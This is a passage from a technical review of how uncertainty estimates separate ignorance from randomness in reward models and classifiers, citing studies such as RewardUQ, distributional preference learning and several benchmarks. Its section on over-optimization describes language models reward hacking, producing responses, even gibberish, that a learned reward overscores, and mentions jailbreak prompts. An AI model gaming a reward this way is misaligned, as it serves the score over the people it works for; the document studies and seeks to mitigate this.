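The difference between the two scores is the reward margin. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, lists several projects that use a small margin as a sign of uncertainty. But the margin carries the same information as the predicted probability, so it measures only total uncertainty. It can also miss epistemic uncertainty entirely. If the network happens to score one of the poems three points higher, it will predict a 95% preference with no evidence for it.

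An ensemble of reward models can pick out the unfamiliar comparison. For example, margins of 2.2, 2.2, −2.2, −2.2 and 0 give the five probabilities from the earlier ensemble example, with 0.425 bits of epistemic uncertainty. With enough training data, all five margins would be close to 0 for a tie or a divided group, and so would the epistemic uncertainty. The ensemble can't distinguish a tie from a divided group, because both look like noise in the labels.

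### What each model counts as noise

*RewardUQ* makes the most common assumptions, which are that every response has one fixed reward and that chance enters only when an annotator turns a difference in reward into a label. All uncertainty about the reward is then epistemic, and the Bradley-Terry formula accounts for all the aleatoric uncertainty. Under that formula, a label is completely random only when the two rewards are equal, so the model represents an evenly divided group of annotators as a tie in reward between the two responses.

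Other developers train the network to predict a mean and a variance for each reward. This makes the reward random too, and extra variance moves the predicted preference toward 50% at any margin. A margin of 3 normally means a 95% preference, but if each reward has a standard deviation of 2, the prediction falls to about 82%. The model can represent a response that people value very differently, but it treats that variation as noise. A single network of this kind does not estimate its epistemic uncertainty.

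Some methods collect several annotations of the same item. Singha (*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, 2026) treats the variance among these annotations as aleatoric and the disagreement among several trained networks as epistemic. But if the annotations come from different people, their variance includes lasting differences in taste.

Annotators can also differ in how reliably they choose. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, assume that an annotator with traits x prefers response a to response b with probability

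1 / (1 + exp(−β(x) [r(a) − r(b)]))

The reward r is the same for everyone, but the rationality parameter β depends on traits such as age, education and familiarity with language models. Two annotators with the same traits get the same β, so the model estimates the consistency of groups rather than individuals. Since choices alone can't separate β from the scale of the reward, one term in the formula for β is fixed in advance.

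They fitted the model to 42,306 comparisons from PRISM, a dataset with feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries. Relative to the baseline groups, β was 0.28 higher for annotators aged 55 to 64 and 0.20 higher for people somewhat familiar with language models. It was 0.08 lower for people who weren't sure whether they had used one directly. Fluent English changed β by only 0.01.

Liu and colleagues interpret these differences as differences in rationality, but varying tastes could also produce them. If the shared reward mostly reflects what older annotators like, younger annotators with firm but different preferences will seem inconsistent. The model also allows β to be negative, which Liu and colleagues describe as non-expert or adversarial behavior, but a minority that reliably wants the opposite of the majority would have a negative β too. Hess and Rose's objection to separating scale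 from taste also applies here.

The model also gives confidence intervals for the reward, which help interpret predictions near 50%. In one example, two film reviews have estimated rewards of 0.494 and 0.472. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −1.14 to 1.18, so for an annotator with a β of 1, the chance of preferring the higher-scoring review could be anywhere from 24% to 77%. A narrow interval around zero would instead have suggested a tie or a divided group.

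| Modelling choice | Counts as noise | Counts as ignorance |
|---|---|---|
| All noise in the label | Everything the shared reward doesn't explain, including differences in taste | Uncertainty about the shared reward |
| A mean and variance for each reward | The predicted variance, plus any noise in the label | Nothing, unless the developer adds an ensemble or similar method |
| Repeated annotations | Variation among annotations of the same item | Disagreement among networks |
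| Consistency that depends on traits | Noise in the label, which is greater for groups with a low β | Sampling error in the reward and in β |

### Disagreement as missing information

None of these choices treats a difference in taste as something the system could learn about a user. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives a general account of what happens when a reward model ignores such differences. "Hidden context" is the paper's term for any information that affects an annotator's choice but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity, the instructions they received, or a passing error of judgment.

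In their example, a chatbot advises high school students on college admissions, and most of its customers come from high-income families. These customers would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students. Suppose that 80% of customers have high incomes and lose 1 unit of value when the chatbot mentions the grant, while the other 20% gain 10. The reward model learns that a response mentioning the grant has a 20% chance of winning, which is 0.72 bits of uncertainty. Across the population, more labels won't reduce this uncertainty. For a single student, all of it is epistemic, because one question about family income would show which response they need.

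Asking first also has the highest average value, at 2, compared with 1.2 for mentioning the grant to everyone and 0 for never mentioning it. A chatbot trained to maximize the learned reward would choose the worst of these three policies and never mention the grant, because the response without it wins 80% of the comparisons.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that standard reward models behave this way in general. With unlimited data, the model ranks responses by their Borda count, a voting rule that here amounts to the average probability that a response beats the alternatives. This ranking doesn't reflect how much each choice matters to the person making it. If the hidden context adds the same kind of independent noise to every response, the ranking usually agrees with the average value. Without such an assumption, no method can always recover the ranking by average value from these comparisons,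 however many there are.

Their remedy, distributional preference learning, trains the reward model to output a distribution of values for each response. In one version, the distribution is normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the probability of preferring a to b is

Φ( (μ_a − μ_b) / √(σ_a² + σ_b²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

Training can find σ even when each comparison has only one label, because a response is compared with several others. Suppose people agree that response B is poor and C is good, with means of −2 and 2 and standard deviations of 0.5, but opinions of A vary widely, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 3. A then beats B 74% of the time and loses to C 74% of the time, while C beats B almost always. A Bradley-Terry model with one score per response that matched both 74% figures would give C only an 89% chance of beating B. A model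 that also learns σ can match all three rates by giving A a large σ.

Siththaranjan and colleagues stress that σ does not come from limited data and would generally remain with infinite data. It also doesn't show how much asking the user a question would help, because an annotator's passing errors and lasting tastes are both hidden context, and both increase σ. If opinions of a response vary, a developer has reason to investigate, but needs annotator identities or repeated labels to know whether the variation is between people.

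The researchers tested the method on a dataset in which half of the labels recorded which response was more helpful and the other half recorded which was less harmful. They measured r², the share of the variance in value that the response itself accounts for, and attributed the rest to hidden context.

| Training data | r², normal distribution | r², categorical distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness labels only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
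| Harmlessness labels only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both, without the instruction | 0.53 | 0.41 |

In both versions, r² is lowest when the model is trained on mixed labels without being given the instruction behind each one. The method therefore detected a hidden variable that the researchers knew was there. But r² differs so much between the two versions that a single value is hard to interpret on its own. The hidden variable was the labelling instruction rather than the annotator, so the test doesn't show how well the method detects differences between people.

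Using the spread helped resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on both kinds of label scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25% of these prompts. Ranking responses by the 1st percentile of the categorical distribution reduced this rate to 13%, and reduced accuracy on helpfulness from 68% to 66%. Ranking by the ordinary score from the same distributional model gave a rate of 32%, so the improvement came from using the spread.

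### The RewardUQ comparison

RewardUQ leaves disagreement between annotators in the label noise and asks how well different methods estimate uncertainty about the shared reward. It compares four:

- An ensemble of 20 small networks that all take their input from one fixed language model.
- An ensemble of eight LoRA adapters, which are small sets of trainable weights added throughout a language model.
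- Dropout with 20 random masks, in a language model fine-tuned directly on preferences, whose reward comes from how much fine-tuning changed the probability of a response.
- A single linear output layer with a Laplace approximation to the posterior over its weights.

The researchers started with Qwen3 language models of 0.6 to 32 billion weights and Skywork reward models of up to 8 billion weights. The Skywork models are Qwen3 models already fine-tuned on about 26 million preference pairs. The researchers chose each method's settings using UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 62,000 comparisons. They then trained on UltraFeedback and two other datasets and tested on RewardBench, a separate benchmark. They ran the adapters and dropout only on models of up to 4 billion weights to limit computation.

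Each method gives an interval for the reward of each response. RewardUQ calls a prediction confident if the intervals of the two responses don't overlap, and its ranking score rises with confident correct predictions and falls with confident wrong ones. The linear layer scored highest in most settings, but the ensemble of small networks beat it when both were trained on UltraFeedback. The starting model mattered more than the method. The linear layer and the small networks can't change the features they get from the starting model, and they did much better with Skywork models than with the general-purpose Qwen3 models.

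Calibration was similar across methods. For the Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion weights trained on UltraFeedback, predicted probabilities differed from observed frequencies by less than 0.1 on average. The error of the upper and lower bounds was below 0.01 for these models and typically below 0.04 across all runs. This error is easy to keep low because it counts only bounds on the wrong side of the observed frequency, so a method that always gave bounds of 0% and 100% would have zero error.

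The ranking scores improved less and less as models grew, which RewardUQ attributes to overconfidence in larger models. The evidence for this explanation is mixed. With the largest Qwen3 model, the bounds from the ensemble of small networks became much less accurate, which fits the explanation. But the calibration plots show that smaller models were slightly overconfident when they made confident predictions.

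The ranking score can favor a method that reports aleatoric uncertainty as epistemic. Suppose that 95% of people prefer the same response in half of the test comparisons and 60% do in the other half, and that a reward model predicts both rates exactly. If it correctly reports no epistemic uncertainty, its score is 0.35. If it instead gives the two responses in each 60% comparison intervals wide enough to overlap, its score rises to 0.51, because it avoids many confident predictions that the labels contradict. The score is a fair test of epistemic uncertainty only if nearly everyone would agree with the benchmark's labels.

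RewardUQ also identifies a problem with ensembles of reward models. Adding the same constant to all of a network's scores doesn't change its predictions, so training doesn't stop different networks' scores from drifting apart. Suppose one network scores two responses 1 and 0, and another scores them 6 and 5. Both predict a 73% preference for the first response, but each response's score has a standard deviation of about 3.5 across the networks. Bounds of two standard deviations on each score would allow a preference anywhere from nearly 0% to nearly 100%. RewardUQ adds a penalty that keeps scores centered on zero. A developer can also avoid the problem by measuring how much the difference between the two scores varies across networks, instead of how much each score varies.

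### What single labels can't verify

RewardUQ notes that the true preference probabilities are unknown in practice, so it checks predictions in groups. Suppose a model predicts 50% for 1,000 comparisons, and people choose the first response in about 500 of them. The predictions are calibrated, but people may be evenly split on every comparison, or they may favor the first response 90% of the time in half of the comparisons and the second response 90% of the time in the rest. In the second case, the epistemic part of the uncertainty is large because a better reward model could predict each choice with 90% confidence. The grouped check can't distinguish the two cases because, with one label per comparison, both give a total of about 500.

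A second label from another randomly chosen annotator would show whether the comparisons were all ties or a mixture of strong preferences, because the two labels would match 50% of the time in the first case and 82% in the second. Telling a tie from a comparison that annotators disagree on would still take a second label from the same person.

In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) replaced the annotators with a model so that they would know the exact probability behind every label. They trained a reward model on a full set of human comparisons between summaries and treated its predictions as the truth. They then sampled new labels from those predictions and trained ensembles on them. This let them compare each ensemble's real error with the disagreement among its members.

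The rank correlation between disagreement and error was at most 0.36, where 1 would mean a perfect ranking of the comparisons by error. Using more or larger networks raised it only modestly. Yet the average predictions of an ensemble trained on the human labels were well calibrated, so good calibration did not guarantee a good epistemic estimate. Gleave and Irving suspect that the networks were too similar, because each began as a copy of the same pre-trained language model with only a new final layer.

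### Choosing which comparisons to label

The most direct use of an epistemic estimate is to decide which comparisons to send to annotators. Gleave and Irving calculate that 100,000 comparisons at five minutes each would take one person more than four years of full-time work, so even a modest reduction in annotation time would be valuable.

They tested this use on human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. At each step, the program drew 16 comparisons at random and selected one to be labeled, up to 4,096 labels. They tried choosing the comparison with a prediction closest to 50%, the one on which the ensemble's members disagreed most, and the one that a randomly chosen member scored highest. None of these rules did significantly better than choosing at random.

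Choosing the prediction closest to 50% has the same weakness as maximum entropy sampling. Gleave and Irving suggest that noise varied greatly between comparisons and was often large enough to obscure the epistemic uncertainty. Choosing by disagreement should avoid this problem if disagreement measures ignorance, but the low correlation suggests that it did so poorly. Gleave and Irving add that selecting from existing pairs may understate the benefit, since a system that could compose new pairs might find more informative ones. They also note that Christiano and colleagues had more success with a similar method in 2017, when it helped in about three quarters of the tasks they tested on simulated robots and Atari games.

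RewardUQ reports that later projects learned reward models from fewer labels. Melo and colleagues (2024) and Dwaracherla and colleagues (2024) used ensembles of small networks on top of a pre-trained language model, and Das and colleagues (2025) used a Bayesian linear layer. In RewardUQ's ensemble of small networks, an optional penalty keeps each network close to its random starting weights, which preserves the variety that Gleave and Irving found lacking. But RewardUQ did not test how well any of its four methods choose comparisons to label, so its rankings don't show which method would save the most labels.

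All of this work aims to reduce uncertainty about the weights. If annotators are divided over brief and detailed answers, another label from a random annotator adds almost no information, and an ensemble with enough data will rightly give the comparison a low priority. The same comparison could be the best one to show a new user, because their choice would reveal which kind of answer they prefer. A developer therefore needs separate rankings of comparisons for training the reward model and for learning about a user.

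### Limiting over-optimization

A language model trained to maximize a learned reward tends to find responses that the reward model scores too highly. This is called over-optimization or reward hacking, and in severe cases the language model produces gibberish that gets a high score. Such responses are often unlike the reward model's training data, so developers have tried subtracting a penalty from the reward when epistemic uncertainty is high.

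Early results are consistent with the limits of ensembles. Coste and colleagues (2024) concluded that reward model ensembles help mitigate overoptimization, and Eisenstein and colleagues (2024) concluded more guardedly that they "mitigate but do not eliminate" reward hacking. If every network in an ensemble has learned to favor long answers, the networks will agree about a long, bad answer, and the penalty for disagreement will be small.

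Liu and colleagues applied the idea to best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes N responses and only the one with the highest reward is kept. Their cautious version keeps the response with the highest lower confidence bound on its reward. They tested four variants of best-of-N at five values of N and scored the chosen responses with another reward model. The cautious version scored higher in 17 of the 20 comparisons.

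Using the intervals made selection slightly better at each N but did not stop over-optimization. As the number of candidates, N, rose from 40 to 128, the judge's average score for ordinary best-of-N fell from 294.7 to 244.3. The score for the cautious version fell almost as much, from 299.8 to 249.7.

Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, build both kinds of uncertainty into the reward. The reward is a weighted sum of a response's features, with the same weights for every response. The features are random to represent ambiguity in people's preferences, and the weights are random to represent the model's ignorance. Training also pushes most features and weights toward zero so that the reward depends on only a few.

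With 40,000 training comparisons and a small language model, this method predicted 74.2% of held-out preferences correctly, compared with 68.8% for an ordinary reward model and 69.9% for an ensemble. On a test where the worse responses were deliberately longer and better formatted, the correlation between length and score was 0.12, compared with 0.49 for the ordinary model. This addresses the kind of shared error that an ensemble misses. But the improvement may come from using few features rather than from the uncertainty estimates, and these results don't show whether either estimate measures the type of uncertainty it is named after.

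Duan and colleagues also trained a language model against a larger version of their reward model. Two human experts compared its answers with those of the original language model on 50 prompts and preferred the new answers 51% of the time and the old ones 31%. One expert called 6% of the pairs ties and the other 30%, which shows how much annotators can differ even in what they count as a tie. The experts didn't compare the new model with one trained on an ordinary reward, so the result doesn't isolate the benefit of the new method.

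Singha's method reduces the reward both when trained networks give different predictions and when annotations vary. The paper reports up to 93.6% fewer incidents of reward hacking than nine other methods in grid worlds and simulated robot control. However, the annotators were simulated, and the method assumes that the reward is most likely to be wrong where the two kinds of uncertainty are high.

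A penalty for disagreement among annotators also has a drawback that a purely epistemic penalty doesn't. It would lower the score of a response that mentions the Pell Grant, because people's opinions of that response vary widely, even though a question about family income would show which students need the grant.

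## Experiments on whether the two estimates come apart

If a method separates the two kinds of uncertainty, more training data should lower its epistemic estimate without changing its aleatoric estimate. When outcomes are made more random, the aleatoric estimate should rise and the epistemic estimate should stay roughly the same. Most experiments use photographs, because researchers can easily blur them, mislabel them or leave them out of training. A few use photographs or texts labeled by several people, which is closer to predicting human behavior.

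### An early comparison

*A Deeper Look into Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Valdenegro-Toro and Saromo Mori, 2022) compared four ways of getting several predictions for one input: an ensemble of five networks, dropout, DropConnect (which switches off single weights instead of units) and Flipout (which draws each weight from a normal distribution). Each prediction consisted of a mean and a variance. The aleatoric estimate was the average of the variances, and the epistemic estimate was the variance of the means.

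In one test, the networks learned a noisy curve from 1,000 points with x between 0 and 10. The noise grew with x, so a correct aleatoric estimate should keep growing beyond 10, but the ensemble and Flipout gave a constant value there. Dropout and DropConnect overestimated epistemic uncertainty on the training data.

The other test used photographs of faces that ten annotators had each sorted into one of eight emotions. The networks learned to predict how the ten votes would divide. The researchers looked at the five test images with the most disagreement. In most cases, the aleatoric probabilities resembled the annotators' votes. The epistemic estimates varied a lot between methods, and Flipout's estimate was zero for all five images, although it was the least accurate method, at 70%. The paper rates ensembles best overall. Five images judged by eye are weak evidence, but they already suggested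 that the size of the epistemic part depends heavily on the method.

### How closely the two estimates agree

In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) tested nineteen methods, mainly on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Twelve of the methods give several predictions or a distribution over them, so the entropy identity applies. For these twelve, they calculated both estimates for every photograph and compared the rankings. The rank correlation was between 0.78 and 0.99, where 1 means the rankings are identical. On a smaller dataset, CIFAR-10, it was at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve.

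A café with estimates like these would gain little from separating the two. If it questioned the customers with the highest epistemic estimates, it would mostly question the ones whose orders it considered most random.

Some correlation between the two estimates is legitimate. ImageNet contains relatively few photographs that resemble its ambiguous ones, so models' epistemic uncertainty about those is also higher. Mucsányi and colleagues put this unavoidable correlation at 0.45 or less by comparing the models' epistemic estimates with the disagreement among annotators. Both measures are imperfect, and errors in either tend to lower the correlation, so the true limit may be higher.

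They also tested each kind of uncertainty separately. For aleatoric uncertainty, they compared each method's estimates with how much annotators disagreed about each photograph, and almost all the methods had a rank correlation between 0.37 and 0.46. For epistemic uncertainty, they checked whether estimates were higher for artificially corrupted photographs. The Mahalanobis method, which measures how far an image's features lie from those of the training images, did best. But it had an advantage, because its developers' procedure tunes it on corrupted images and the test used the same level of corruption. The advantage disappeared at the next level of corruption.

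The Mahalanobis scores had almost no relation to annotator disagreement. Mucsányi and colleagues paired them with the uncertainty of an ordinary network and found a correlation of only 0.15 between the two. They consider such pairs a promising way to separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. The method is less promising for predicting people, because the scores measure distance from the training data and a new customer's empty record is not far from that data.

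### Changing one kind of uncertainty at a time

De Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, object that correlation is the wrong test. If the two true uncertainties are correlated, correct estimates of them should be too. For example, a café's occasional visitors have short records, and if they also have weaker habits than the regulars, both kinds of uncertainty are higher for them. A low correlation proves little either, since replacing one of the estimates with random numbers would also produce one.

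De Jong and colleagues instead changed one kind of uncertainty and watched both estimates. In the data experiment, they trained networks on between 1% and 100% of a dataset. In the noise experiment, they kept all the data and randomly swapped the labels of between 0% and 100% of the examples. They used the loss of accuracy to measure how far the true uncertainty had grown, and combined the results into one error score:

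error = ¼ ( |ρ(A, noise) − 1| + |ρ(E, data) − 1| + |ρ(A, data)| + |ρ(E, noise)| )

A and E are the aleatoric and epistemic estimates, and ρ is the correlation between an estimate and the loss of accuracy in the named experiment. The first two terms measure whether each estimate responds to its own kind of uncertainty, and the last two measure whether it is unaffected by the other kind.

A model that separates the two uncertainties perfectly scores 0. If a model instead gave its total uncertainty as both its epistemic and its aleatoric estimate, both estimates would respond fully in both experiments. Its first two terms would be 0 and its last two would be 1, for a score of 0.5. De Jong and colleagues point out that such a model would pass any test that checks only the first two terms, as most earlier tests did.

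The table gives scores for two ways of separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. In the first, each network predicts a mean and a variance for its raw scores, as in the 2022 comparison. The second uses the entropy identity.

| Method | Mean and variance, average of four datasets | Entropy, average of four datasets | Entropy, brain recordings only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 0.729 | 0.460 | 0.608 |
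| DropConnect | 0.564 | 0.459 | 0.811 |
| Flipout | 0.507 | 0.363 | 0.448 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.590 | 0.434 | 0.531 |
| Total uncertainty reported twice | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

On average, the entropy split did better than reporting the total twice, and the alternative did worse. Flipout had the best average, although it had shown no epistemic uncertainty in the 2022 tests. The newer study used it with a different prior, so details like the prior affect the results.

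The brain recordings come from brain-computer interface research and are the only measurements of people in the table. Three of the four methods scored above 0.5 on them. De Jong and colleagues suspect that the cause is noisy signals, noisy labels and small datasets, all of which are common in behavioral data too.

Most of the error came from the aleatoric estimate, which changed with the amount of data. On CIFAR-10 it rose as the training set grew, whereas Wimmer and colleagues had found that it usually fell. The training procedure may explain the difference. De Jong and colleagues trained for longer on small datasets to prevent underfitting, and an underfitted network tends to make uncertain predictions on all inputs.

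The best result came from an ensemble trained from scratch on ImageNet. Its epistemic estimate had a correlation of about 0.97 with the loss of accuracy in the data experiment and only 0.015 in the noise experiment. Its aleatoric estimate responded almost perfectly to noise, but it responded nearly as strongly to the amount of data, with a correlation of 0.947. The result is still encouraging for a system that has to decide when to ask, because that decision depends on the epistemic estimate.

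The test uses a correlation, which ignores the size of the estimates, so an epistemic estimate a hundred times too small could still pass. A system that used such an estimate to calculate the value of asking a question would almost never ask one. De Jong and colleagues also acknowledge that their experiments compare whole datasets and may miss errors on individual examples.

The noise experiment assumes that randomness leaves epistemic uncertainty unchanged, which is more accurate when that uncertainty is measured by entropy than by variance. Suppose one customer has ordered five teas and five coffees, another has ordered ten teas, and every probability of ordering tea was considered equally likely before their first orders. The exact epistemic part of the entropy is nearly the same for both, at 0.058 bits for the first customer and 0.051 bits for the second, but the epistemic variance is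 0.0192 for the first and 0.0059 for the second. A correct variance estimate would therefore be higher for the more random customer, and the test would count that as an error.

### Copies of one pretrained network

Many current predictors start from a large pretrained network, which seems to make the two kinds of uncertainty harder to separate. De Jong and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of one ImageNet-pretrained network on CIFAR-10. The epistemic estimates were far smaller than those of networks trained from scratch, and each estimate had a correlation above 0.9 with the kind of uncertainty it was not meant to measure. The error score was 0.545, compared with 0.332 for networks trained from scratch. Using total uncertainty for both estimates would have scored slightly better than the fine-tuned networks did.

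A likely reason is that the copies stay close to their common starting point and make similar predictions, as Gleave and Irving suspected of their reward models. The ensemble's small size also contributes, but only a little. For Ana, the average estimate would be 0.49 bits from three independent networks and 0.65 from ten.

Network size may also matter, since Christensen and colleagues found smaller epistemic shares in larger, more confident networks. A small epistemic estimate from a large model can therefore reflect real knowledge, excessive confidence or a lack of variety among the copies. The results of Mucsányi and colleagues differ between datasets. De Jong and colleagues suggest that pretraining may also explain some of these differences, since the network used for ImageNet was pretrained.

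If a model of human choice starts from a single pretrained language model, as Centaur does, close agreement among several fine-tuned copies would be weak evidence that its epistemic uncertainty about a participant is low.

### Questions with several right answers

When a person chooses partly at random, the best a model can do is match the probabilities of the choices, whereas most photographs have one correct label. In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) tested whether uncertainty estimates for language models still work when there is no single correct answer.

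They contrast two medical questions. A patient with type 1 diabetes lacks one hormone, insulin, so a model should give that answer all its probability. Several drugs treat type 2 diabetes, and a model should divide its probability among them. If p* is the true distribution of answers and p is the model's, the total uncertainty is the cross-entropy, which divides into two parts:

CE(p*, p) = H(p*) + KL(p* ‖ p)

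The entropy H(p*) is the aleatoric part. Tomov and colleagues call the divergence KL(p* ‖ p) the epistemic part. It measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones, which is the actual error that an epistemic estimate should predict.

To measure this error, they introduced two datasets of questions with known answer distributions, MAQA* and AmbigQA*. They estimated the distributions from how often the relevant facts occur together in data. One question asks for the name of a princess in the film *Frozen*. The counts were 188 for Elsa and 91 for Anna, so the estimated true probabilities are about 67% and 33%. Another asks for one component of the "fire triangle", and heat, fuel and oxygen each have a probability of about a third.

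The paper first explains why simple estimates work so well on ordinary questions. When a question has one right answer, H(p*) is zero and the error is −log p(right answer). A model that spreads its probability evenly over four answers gives the right one 25%, so its error is 2 bits. High entropy therefore guarantees a large error. A model with low entropy can still be confidently wrong, but not very often if it is accurate on average.

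Ensembles benefit in the same way. If each question has one answer and the members are accurate, each member is nearly certain, so the average entropy of their predictions is close to zero. Almost all the total uncertainty is then disagreement among members, and the epistemic estimate nearly equals the total. Good results on such questions are therefore no evidence that a method can separate the two kinds of uncertainty.

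With several right answers, the link between entropy and error breaks. The table shows three models answering the question about *Frozen*.

| Model's probabilities for Elsa and Anna | Entropy of the prediction | Actual error |
|---|---|---|
| 67% and 33% | 0.91 bits | 0 bits |
| 50% and 50% | 1 bit | 0.09 bits |
| 99% and 1% | 0.08 bits | 1.29 bits |

The model with the lowest entropy has by far the largest error. No other formula based on p alone can fix this, because the error also depends on the truth. For any prediction over K answers, the error is zero if the truth matches the prediction exactly. If the right answer is always the one to which the model assigns the lowest probability, the error is at least log K, since that probability is at most 1/K.

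On the new datasets, the estimates' ability to identify the model's errors dropped to near-random. The estimation methods belong to three families, which measure how much a model's answers vary, how much several models disagree, or what a model's internal states contain. The theory explains only the first two families' success on ordinary questions.

For ensembles, Tomov and colleagues give an example in which each member is certain of a different answer and the truth is that all the answers are equally likely. The members disagree as much as possible, but their average prediction is exactly right, so disagreement in an ensemble doesn't always indicate error. Mutual information can still be the right quantity, because it equals the average error of the combined prediction if one of the candidates is true. Whichever drink Ana prefers, a prediction of 50% has an error of 0.714 bits, which is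 the epistemic part of her uncertainty. For Ben, the error is 0.007 bits. In Tomov and colleagues' example, every candidate is false. In practice, ensembles of language models don't supply the right candidates.

Grünefeld and colleagues found that their gradient-based estimate scored near chance on factual trivia questions, even though these have a single right answer. They conclude that uncertainty about the weights is more informative when plausible answers conflict than when a question tests memorized facts.

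Of these experiments, Tomov and colleagues' comes closest to predicting people who choose at random. Its definition of error suits that purpose better than it suits judging answers. A model that always replies "Elsa" is always right, but its error is infinite under this definition because it assigns zero probability to "Anna". That is fair if the model is meant to predict what people will say, but strange if it only has to answer correctly.

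The counts, however, describe a population. Tomov and colleagues exclude questions that a clarification would resolve, and treat the remaining variation in answers as irreducible. But if one person always says Elsa and another always says Anna, part of H(p*) is epistemic for a model that predicts individuals.

### Raters with different habits

The same problem affects tests that use disagreement between expert raters. *ValUES* (Kahl, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) studied image segmentation, in which a network marks the exact area an object occupies. Two widely cited papers had claimed that slightly altering the input image and comparing the predictions captures aleatoric uncertainty, but a later paper claimed that it captures epistemic uncertainty. According to Kahl and colleagues, neither side had tested its claim.

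Their own design checks whether each estimate responds to each kind of uncertainty, which makes four questions. For aleatoric uncertainty, they compared maps of the estimate with maps of where raters disagreed. For epistemic uncertainty, they checked whether the estimate was higher for images of an unfamiliar kind. They used three sources of data:

- Artificial spheres and cubes, with blurred edges on the spheres and three simulated raters who drew the borders in different styles.
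- Lung scans in which four experts had each marked the same nodules, with nodules of a different texture or malignancy as the unfamiliar images.
- Street scenes from a video game, in which the researchers changed the labels of some classes at random with a probability of one third, with real street photographs as the unfamiliar images.

They conclude that separation works on simulated data but not necessarily on real data. Ensembles were the most robust method across the practical tasks.

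The three sources differ in the kind of variation counted as aleatoric. The labels in the street scenes were changed at random, so no information about the labeler would help predict them. A rater's style is a lasting habit, and a network given the rater's identity could learn to predict the next border that rater draws. Kahl and colleagues count both as aleatoric, which is reasonable when the network has to predict the label of an unknown rater. A system that predicts individuals would need to treat style as learnable.

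### Evidence that the estimates can behave separately

*Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues, 2026) reports better separation. It gets the two estimates from different parts of a network instead of splitting one total. The system reads a text, such as a restaurant review, and predicts attributes like the quality of the service before it judges the review as a whole. Five sets of trainable weights each predict the attributes, and the variance between their predictions is the epistemic estimate. The aleatoric estimate comes from a separate output, trained on annotators' labels to predict how ambiguous the text is.

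On restaurant reviews, the aleatoric estimate had a rank correlation of 0.785 with the annotators' uncertainty, compared with at most 0.356 for the other methods. Removing the separate aleatoric output lowered this correlation to 0.356 but barely changed the epistemic estimate's correlation with errors. Using 15 sets of weights instead of three raised the epistemic correlation from 0.189 to 0.312 and barely changed the aleatoric one. Each estimate was therefore affected mainly by changes to its own part of the network, as the design intended.

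It is less clear whether each estimate measures what it should. The epistemic estimate predicts errors only modestly well. On a dataset with 28 emotions, which is closer to the task of inferring what people feel, the best scores from any version of the system were 0.103 for errors and 0.198 for annotator disagreement.

The figure of 0.785 also needs careful interpretation because it measures how often annotators answered "unknown". More than half of the labels in the review data were "unknown", including 75% of those for noise level. If a review never mentions noise, every annotator may answer "unknown" and so agree perfectly. The estimate may therefore detect missing information more than differences of opinion.

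In another of the paper's experiments, which supports this reading, the researchers replaced some of the network's attribute predictions with the correct values. Correcting the attributes with the highest aleatoric estimates raised accuracy on the reviews by 18.7 percentage points, while correcting those with the highest epistemic estimates raised it by 6.4. Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that human input is most informative where the aleatoric estimate is high. But if a person can supply the missing value, the uncertainty is epistemic for any system that can ask, as with Hou and colleagues' clarifying questions.

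*probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026), which presents a software package and a large benchmark, also reports mixed results on the practical value of the split. Ensembles clearly beat a single network at using epistemic estimates to detect unfamiliar photographs. But for choosing which examples to label, total uncertainty consistently worked better than the epistemic estimate on two tabular datasets, even though the epistemic estimate should suit that task. No method beat an ordinary network that requested labels where its two most likely classes were closest in probability, and most did worse than an ordinary network that chose at random.

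Hofman and colleagues suggest that aleatoric uncertainty is high near the boundary between classes, where labels are useful. They add that the epistemic rule may be sound in principle but fail because the estimates are poor. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* reports experiments in which selecting by the epistemic score yielded better training data than selecting by entropy. The benchmark's rankings changed between tabular data and photographs, so neither result is conclusive.

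In the benchmark, the two estimates separate most clearly on a stream of data that changes partway through. An ensemble of decision trees predicted each new example and then learned from it. When the examples suddenly started coming from a different, noisier region, the epistemic estimate rose briefly, then fell as the trees learned about the region. The aleatoric estimate rose and stayed high, because more learning couldn't remove the noise. Both estimates behaved as they should, though Hofman and colleagues describe their case studies as illustrations.

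The same method could work for individual people if the stream were one customer's orders, because the trees' disagreement would then include uncertainty about that customer, but most customers order too rarely for this.

### From photographs to people

The image results apply best to uncertainty about the weights. Like an image classifier, a network that predicts choices from a description of the options takes one input and outputs one distribution over outcomes. There is no obvious reason why its aleatoric estimate would be more stable than an image classifier's when the amount of data changes, or why its fine-tuned copies would disagree more.

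They carry over less well to randomness, because the tests use several kinds of variation and call them all aleatoric.

| Source of variation in the test | Could a model that knew the person predict it better? |
|---|---|
| Researchers change labels at random | No |
| Ten annotators vote on an emotion | Probably, if annotators differ in lasting ways |
| Answers occur at different rates in text | Probably, if people have usual answers |
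| Raters draw borders in their own styles | Yes |
| A review leaves something out | Only if the model knows the reviewer's experience |

Only the first row corresponds to a person who chooses by chance. Hofman and colleagues state that they treat the annotators' votes as the truth and don't consider whether each annotator was guessing or sure. That is sensible for predicting the vote of a random annotator. But it leaves out whether a particular person is guessing or sure, which determines whether a question is worth asking when predicting that person.

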